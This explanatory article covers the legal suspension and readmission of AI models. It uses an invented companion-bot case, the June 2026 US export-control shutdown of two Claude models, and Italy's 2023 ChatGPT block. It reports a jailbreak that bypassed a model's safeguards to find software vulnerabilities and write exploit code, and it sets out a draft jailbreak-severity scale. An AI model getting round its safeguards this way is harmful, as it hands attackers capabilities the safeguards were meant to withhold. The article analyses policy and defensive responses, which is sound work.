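# Banning a specific AI model and the conditions for its return

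## What does it mean to ban a particular AI model?

A ban on a particular AI model is a legal order that forbids people from offering or using one named model, usually because somebody has found a fault in it. For example, the model might help people break into computer networks or encourage distressed users to hurt themselves. Some bans are permanent, but under others the developer can repair the fault, show an authority that the repair works, and get permission to offer the model again, at first under supervision.

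Governments have little experience banning specific AI models. In June 2026 a US export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two named Claude models for everyone while its other models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping an AI system in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies when a stopped system may restart. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of them no stop occurred.

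### What else people call a ban

Most arguments about "banning AI" concern bans on more than a single model. A class ban covers every product of a certain type, whoever makes it. For example, some proposals would keep companion bots (chatbots that simulate a human companion) away from children. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that these proposals would really work as recalls, because a company could bring its bot back after redesigning it to meet safety standards. So products can return from a class ban too. Unlike a class ban, which applies even to a company whose bot has never hurt anyone, a ban on one model requires a finding based on evidence about that model.

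Brookings says that no company can make its companion bot safe alone, because it would lose users to more engaging rivals, and that a rule for everyone removes this problem. This favours a class ban over a ban on one model, which leaves the problem in place. While a single-model ban lasts, the banned company's users can move to competitors that may have the same fault.

A general pause is broader than a ban on one model because it would slow or halt the development of more capable models across the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to deliberately pace development. Perez points out that such proposals leave open how to stop a system that is already running.

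Developers also retire old models and sometimes pull a new one in embarrassment. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after contact with the internet had turned it into what *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) calls "a fascist". Companies usually withdraw harmful products themselves. *What Comes After Harm* (2025), a study of responses to AI harm, counted 97 cases in which AI companies led the removal of content or the recall of a product, far more than any other group led. That figure combines deleted posts with recalled products, so it is a poor guide to how often companies withdraw whole models. A company that withdraws a product voluntarily can bring it back without satisfying any authority.

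### Model, service and company

A model is a trained program, stored as numbers called weights, that turns an input into an output. It is of little use to most people until someone adds an interface, and usually standing instructions, filters and tools such as web search. The model and these additions together make up an AI system, or service. One company may provide all of it, or one may train the model and rent it to others, who build services on it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* also distinguishes models from systems, treating a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

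*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of a typical chatbot into those that belong to the model and those that belong to the wider system. The model includes the weights, the architecture (the specification of how the weights combine in a calculation), and any small trained add-ons that adjust the weights. The standing instructions and the documents that the chatbot looks up while answering belong to the system. Filters are harder to classify because they sit outside the main model, but some of them are themselves trained programs.

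A regulator who bans a model by its trade name can fail to ban what they intended, because companies often sell a model together with its filters and call the bundle "the model". If the name refers to the weights, adding a new filter does not change what is banned, but if it refers to the bundle, the same weights can return with a better safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model will do for users, such as training it to refuse or adding a classifier that blocks requests. Two trade names can also refer to the same model. According to Perez, the two Claude products of June 2026 were the same model with different safeguards.

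Sun and colleagues describe cases in which the layers came apart:

- In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, the service. Part of its complaint concerned personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model underneath. OpenAI added disclosures and user rights, and the service came back, but the company never said publicly whether it had removed or isolated that data.
- Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, settled a lawsuit on terms that restricted access to its database of faces. The settlement left the recognition algorithm alone, so Clearview could go on selling it without the database.
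- In 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. They blamed the model, which another company had made. The court looked instead at how they had instructed and configured it.

In the AlienChat case, a ban on the model would have penalized the wrong party and disrupted every other service that used the model. An order against a whole company also takes away its harmless models, and it may not remove the faulty one if other firms hold copies.

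### From restricted access to deletion

The table lists the measures authorities can take, roughly from mildest to harshest. The harsher ones are usually harder to undo.

| Measure | What it does | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Bars some users or some uses | The authority lifts the limit |
| Suspension | Bars offering or using the model for a time | The term ends, or the authority ends it |
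| Withdrawal | Stops any further supply | The authority allows supply again |
| Recall | Also reaches copies already supplied, by return, repair or disabling | The authority agrees, and users get a working copy back |
| Revocation of a permit | Takes away the licence the developer needs | The developer applies afresh |
| Ordered deletion | Makes the developer destroy the weights | The developer trains a new model |

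The order is only rough. A recall that installs a filter overnight costs a developer less than a year's suspension.

An essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that US federal agencies should stop using Grok, xAI's model, once evidence shows that its risks are incompatible with the government's own standards. This is an example of restricted access, because such a rule would not apply to private customers.

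Withdrawal and recall are terms from product safety law, and Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines both. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the definition of recall therefore excludes a chatbot on someone's home computer for personal use. Both definitions refer to AI systems and don't mention models, for which the Act has separate rules.

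Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because switching off the servers ends both new supply and existing use. They differ for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer. Withdrawal would close the official download page, while recall would have to reach every copy on every machine. Recall is easier for software in one respect, because a company can send updates to products it has already sold, and Lemley and Casey think courts may order that. But they balk at an "upgrade" whose only purpose is to disable a product held by someone who was never party to the case.

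A government can ban an AI model by revoking its licence only if models are licensed. The United States has no federal licence for AI models, and Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 expressly stated that it did not authorise one.

Lemley and Casey call deletion the "robot death penalty". They would use it rarely, because it destroys whatever the program did well along with the fault. They would require strong evidence of net harm and the absence of any less intrusive remedy. They add that it makes no sense to destroy one copy and leave identical ones running. Unlike an execution, deletion can be reversed as long as a copy survives.

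A long enough suspension can have the same effect as deletion. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which considers AI systems that the law treats as persons, says that a temporary suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion, and recommends periodic reviews for that reason. The problem doesn't depend on legal personhood, since a commercial model that stays off while rivals release newer ones may have no customers when it returns.

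### A suspension from start to finish

A complete scheme has eight stages: trigger, order, halt, repair, proof, re-authorisation, probation, and a final decision that either lifts the remaining restrictions or bans the model permanently. An invented case shows how they fit together. A company sells a companion chatbot called Pip, which runs on the company's own model, Pip-3. Two other firms rent Pip-3, one for a homework tutor and one for a hotel booking assistant.

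In January two hospitals report patients who injured themselves after weeks of talking to Pip. (Brookings says that real bots have convinced users to harm themselves.) The regulator repeats the conversations from test accounts, and Pip encourages self-harm in 40 of 1,000 attempts. That is the trigger, the event or finding that allows or requires an authority to act. Laws can make the trigger easier or harder to meet. The EU AI Act counts serious harm to a person's health as a "serious incident" even if the AI system led to it only indirectly, so under similar wording the hospital reports might be enough. Another law might require the test results as well. The company will probably object that the testers' conversations were unrealistic, and somebody has to decide whose evidence counts.

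On 1 February the regulator suspends the model for six months. It suspends the model, not just Pip, because its staff also tested the homework tutor and found the same fault there. The hotel assistant shuts down too, although nobody has complained about it. The order covers any successor model, meaning a later version or derivative that could take Pip-3's place. Without that clause, the company could make a small change and release "Pip-4" in March.

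The next step is to halt Pip. Perez compares some shutdowns to that of a chemical plant, where stopping abruptly can cause the release that the operators want to prevent. Pip poses a milder version of this problem, because some users depend on it emotionally and losing it overnight might harm them. So the regulator blocks new accounts at once, gives existing users ten days' notice and a helpline number, and has Pip's most dangerous replies filtered in the meantime. It also orders the company to keep the weights and chat logs, which investigators will need.

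The developer repairs the model according to a list of rehabilitation conditions, which state what it must fix and prove before the model may return. "Make Pip safe" would be too vague. Lemley and Casey explain that a US court cannot just order a defendant to obey the law and must say clearly what it requires. They suggest ordering a result and letting the company find the method. Here the regulator requires the company to show that Pip-3 encourages self-harm in fewer than one in 10,000 test conversations and directs users in danger to human help. The company retrains the model and adds a classifier. Lemley and Casey also warn that code written quickly is often bad, which is a reason to give the company months rather than days.

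In June the company submits its proof as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outside testers try the model on conversations the company has never seen.

Then the regulator must decide on re-authorisation, the official permission to offer the model again. If the proof is not ready on 1 August, the law could let the suspension lapse unless the regulator can justify renewing it, or it could keep the model off until the developer has made its case, however long that takes. The sources disagree about who should carry this burden. Brookings wants companies to prove their products safe before putting them back on the market. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* suggests that the government should have to justify each extension, though its concern there is for the AI, not the company. Until the law settles this point, a fixed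 term of six months does little to establish when the model can return. In Pip's case the evidence arrives in time, and the regulator allows the model back for adults only.

For the next year Pip-3 is on probation. The company reports incidents monthly, outside testers return every quarter, and the regulator can suspend the model again if the failure rate rises above the limit. The conditions end if the year goes well, but the regulator can ban Pip-3 permanently if the fault keeps coming back.

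### Rehabilitation and probation

"Probation" and "parole" are criminal justice terms for people. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Probation* defines probation as a sentence that releases a person into the community under supervision and certain conditions. A textbook from LOUIS, Louisiana's academic library network, says its main purpose is rehabilitation. The textbook distinguishes probation from parole, in which the offender goes to prison first. A model that returns after six months offline is therefore closer to a parolee, but "probation" is the usual word.

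A firm can literally be put on probation. Under the US Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010), a court imposes probation on an organisation if this is necessary to ensure internal changes that make future crimes less likely. A firm has managers who can change its procedures, and it can lose money if they don't.

Calling a ban on a model a punishment is a figure of speech. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Some scholars have still matched human punishments to AI equivalents, such as deletion for the death penalty, and *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) suggests that the public may want to see the AI itself punished. Abbott and Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, think there is a coherent case for punishing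 AI but reject the idea because its drawbacks are too great and it would disrupt the law too much. They prefer to adjust the criminal law that applies to people and perhaps expand civil liability.

For a product, rehabilitation means repair, and probation means a monitored return to the market. The developer makes the repairs and submits the reports, so the conditions have to bind the developer. The metaphor is also imperfect because a prisoner who reforms is still the same person, whereas Lemley and Casey remark that changing a robot's code essentially replaces the robot with a new one. If the company retrained Pip-3 heavily enough, the regulator would be readmitting a model it had never banned, and the old test results would be weak evidence of how the new one behaves.

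## How were two Claude models banned and readmitted in the United States in June 2026?

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 went through most of the stages of the invented Pip case in nineteen days, from a US government order on 12 June 2026 to their return on 1 July. No statute set out those stages, and officials improvised with a letter about export licences. Officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the fault that prompted the letter.

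### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both versions of the model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that, as Perez explains, diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The classifiers mattered because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

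The government had seen Fable 5 before the public did. Anthropic says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Two accounts of how the government responded to the planned release come from people close to Anthropic, not from the government. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the source said that the government had approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the source made the weaker claim that officials were notified of the release several times and did not object.

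On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon phoned administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found, meaning a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had an obvious reason not to invent a problem. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Anthropic later said that the technique in Amazon's report led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

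Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. The deadline passed with Fable 5 still running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) attributes the 90-minute deadline to the Commerce directive, but by this timeline it came from the phone call, hours before the letter arrived.

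The letter barred only foreign nationals, so Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, cyber defenders working for America's international partners.

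Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to make Fable 5 unavailable to everyone and knew that an order about foreigners would do so. The phone call supports this reading, because officials used it to ask Anthropic to take the models down altogether, hours before the letter about nationality arrived.

### The export licence requirement

The government restricted both models through a licence requirement rather than a formal ban. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it must apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Such a letter works as a suspension with no end date, lasting until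 the government grants a licence or withdraws the requirement.

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one. An ordinary licence application would also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

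The letter rested on two legal powers. A regulation on military intelligence lets BIS control exports that could help intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

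Lutnick wrote that the models might end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he did not say what those users would do with them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies this as a gap in the letter, and also finds that the letter's reach does not match the regulation it cites. The regulation is about particular countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality, so the same ban applied to a Canadian engineer and a Russian intelligence officer. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government described its evidence only verbally.

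It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably count. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. *Harvard Law Review* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of technology. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. But he pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered it. The question is now before a court in a lawsuit filed on 23 June.

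### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also said Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that it is hard to call a bypass that makes a cyberweapon usable anything but serious.

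Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The company then tried the tasks in Amazon's report on less capable models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and the eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all reproduce it. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models for this reason would halt nearly all new releases.

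Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that defenders would normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company that weekend.

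Anthropic judged the technique by what it had produced, which was unremarkable, while officials considered what else the model might do once its safeguards were bypassed. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5 can find the same bugs, because nobody fears what else it might do if jailbroken.

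This reasoning holds only if the technique could have exposed more than the examples in the report show. Axios's sources say that Amazon accessed parts of the model that threaten national security. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The government could have settled the point by publishing a test, but Perez notes that it disclosed no specific national security finding. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

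The public evidence supports Anthropic's side of the argument about this particular flaw. Its conduct that Friday is harder to defend, because it kept Fable 5 online despite hours of requests to take it down. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic argues that it could hardly judge a threat that officials would not describe.

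Other motives may have played a part. Semafor reported that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

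The confusion about reasons mattered because each reason implied a different condition for restoring access. If the jailbreak was the problem, Anthropic could patch it. If the worry was foreign military intelligence, better screening of users might help more than a patch. And one official told Axios, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could do little about that. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for information that a developer in Anthropic's position would want on the first day of a ban: what criteria he would use to restore access, on what timeline, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

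### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four points:

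- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example when no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

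Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would behave identically, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

If Anthropic is right about the eight other models, Amazon's finding belongs at or near the bottom of the scale. The officials would still have reason to worry, because the score for capability gain depends on what testers have extracted so far, and a jailbreak that has yielded only trivial results might later yield something worse. The score for breadth partly addresses this, but it too depends on how many tasks somebody has tried. Even with a perfect scale, a government would still have to decide which level justifies taking a model away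 from its users.

### The return

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed it to return to more than 100 approved organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. He lifted the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time".

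This order of events makes sense if the government was relying on careful selection of users to keep the model safe. A bank's security team is a smaller risk than the general public, even with a less restricted model. But outsiders cannot check the selection because, according to Protect Democracy, neither the organisations' names nor the selection criteria are public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a post in which he cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach forbidden users. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The government still had a say in access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on extending access to more Glasswing partners at home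 and abroad, although the law no longer required a licence for any of them.

The main fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only one known technique and doesn't measure how well the model would resist a new one. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also causes more refusals of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, and users had complained about this before the ban.

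CAISI tested the safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers praised safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate two weeks earlier. CAISI's own account is missing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models.

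Anthropic also made promises about the future:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will assign technical staff to work with the testers.
- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and set aside computing power for joint research with the government.
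- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The company was already doing some of this, having worked with US government partners on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

### Was it probation?

Lutnick's letter of 30 June comes closest to a probation order. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw it for Reuters, report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could revisit its decision and bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises, or "should circumstances change".

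The models' return looks partly like probation, since their developer took on duties and the authority can ban the models again if the developer breaks its commitments. Perez sees the episode as a reopening in stages that depended on evidence.

The two sets of terms are less alike in their details. Pip's probation lasted a year, but Anthropic's duties have no end date in the parts of the letter that Reuters reported, and they extend to models that did not yet exist. The regulator could ban Pip again if its failure rate rose above a stated limit. Lutnick set no such limit. The phrase "should circumstances change" lets the department act even if Anthropic has kept every promise, whereas a person on probation who does everything the court asked can expect to stay free.

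The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also offers nothing to businesses that had built on the models, although the shutdown disrupted their work. In effect, Anthropic received permission that the government can take back at will, with some promises attached. Supervision may well be close in practice, given how often the two sides met in June, but the arrangement does not specify what a developer would have to do to complete it.

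### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on how the government would examine powerful models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

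An earlier draft set the window at 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after Sacks and technology leaders reportedly objected by phone. One worry about the draft was that voluntary review could become a licensing system. The final order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

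The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a stark contradiction between that sentence and Commerce's treatment of Anthropic. This is hard to dispute as a matter of policy, but the sentence is legally narrower than it sounds, since it only limits what officials may read into one section of the order. It doesn't remove their powers under other statutes, and Commerce acted under export control law. The framework was also unfinished in June, so Anthropic had no completed procedure to follow or break.

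On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only as a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It had planned a public launch but limited the release at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to wider access. Axios reported that on 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

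GPT-5.6's developer had finished the model but waited for officials to approve its release. This was not a ban, because the public had never had access to the model and no order forbade releasing it. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that go back to 2024.

Many observers, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and some on the right, concluded that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had said when Trump signed the order that it would in effect create involuntary pre-approval, and by the end of the month he considered himself proved right. Some of the best evidence comes from officials. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the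 bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the order.

There are arguments against the label. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for Congress, describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warns that it will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. A developer that has received no letter can still lawfully release a model without asking permission. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI acted out of fear of being treated like Anthropic. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the government, and the Center for American Progress infers the motive from the timing.

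Calling the arrangement "licensing" may make it sound more predictable than it is. A licensed company knows what it must show and can usually rely on its licence once it has one. If Reuters's source is right, Anthropic had government approval for Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government banned the model three days later. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a power with no public rules, which a president could use to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

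### The unpublished framework

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is not classified, but the White House did not publish it. An official said that just because documents were unclassified did not mean the government was "going to broadcast them to everyone".

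Leaks have revealed some of the framework's terms. Sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models (those without openly available weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that it does not clearly define "national-security risk" either. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will review it. Smaller developers told *Fortune* that they fear customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

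The exclusion of open models is awkward given the dispute over Fable 5. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, an AI and national security non-profit, told Reuters that it is still unclear how the administration will treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Many of these models are open, so a rule that excludes open models does not cover them, and no developer can switch them off.

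Protect Democracy asked four agencies on 7 August, under the Freedom of Information Act, for the framework's text, participants, terms and criteria for granting access, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. It sued the agencies on 1 September, and the government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement the administration had reached with Protect Democracy in September. Developers that received a briefing have some idea of what the government expects of a new model, but their customers, their smaller competitors and the public have to rely on leaks.

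## How have other governments blocked AI services and let them return?

Three years before the US government's letter to Anthropic, Italy took ChatGPT offline and published its conditions for the service's return. On 11 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, gave OpenAI nine requirements, each with a deadline. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline.

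Governments have since blocked other chatbots, including the Chinese service DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. The orders applied to services and did not name a model. They relied on privacy law or on rules about illegal content.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and some payment card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press and opened an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the case.

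The Garante had four main complaints, largely unrelated to the bug. OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for training the models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI set a minimum age of 13, but nothing stopped younger children from signing up.

On 30 March the authority's president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He used an emergency procedure and a power in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A chatbot cannot answer users without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a ban on the service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

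Within days OpenAI had met the Garante by video and asked it to lift the order. The nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) were the reply. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and ChatGPT could return as soon as it had done so. It had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT
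- show users that notice before they registered, or when they next logged in
- give people in Italy a tool for objecting to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from others
- give users a similar tool for the data in their own chats
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that does not require consent
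- ask all users their age and turn away minors.

The other two conditions had deadlines after ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance with the Garante, and submit a plan for verifying users' ages properly by 31 May. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models that ChatGPT then used.

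OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned the same day. The Garante said OpenAI had "sent a note in which it illustrates the measures" (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023). Officials could check some of the changes themselves, since anyone can check whether a website has a privacy notice. But in its own account of how OpenAI responded, the Garante describes letters and doesn't mention tests.

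OpenAI's letter also left gaps. The company was still researching how to correct false information, and in the meantime it offered an email address and a form. The condition allowed deletion instead of correction, so this may have been enough. The age check was supposed to turn away minors, but OpenAI's version admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed that a parent had agreed. The Garante let the service return anyway and welcomed the company's "steps forward".

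### After ChatGPT's return

The Garante was dissatisfied with OpenAI's information campaign. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had complied, citing a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, notices in two newspapers, a web page and a planned video. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected strongly and asked for a new plan within days. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, but the Garante found these below its expectations too and would not let the company use its logo. They disagreed less over age verification. In September, OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen an outside firm, Yoti, which can check an identity document or estimate a person's age from a selfie.

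The Garante had reserved the right to step in again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI did not meet the conditions properly. It added OpenAI's failure over the campaign to its wider investigation rather than using that right to block ChatGPT, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. The other breaches it found were an unreported data leak, training without a proper legal basis, poor information for users and the missing age checks. It also ordered a second campaign, lasting six months.

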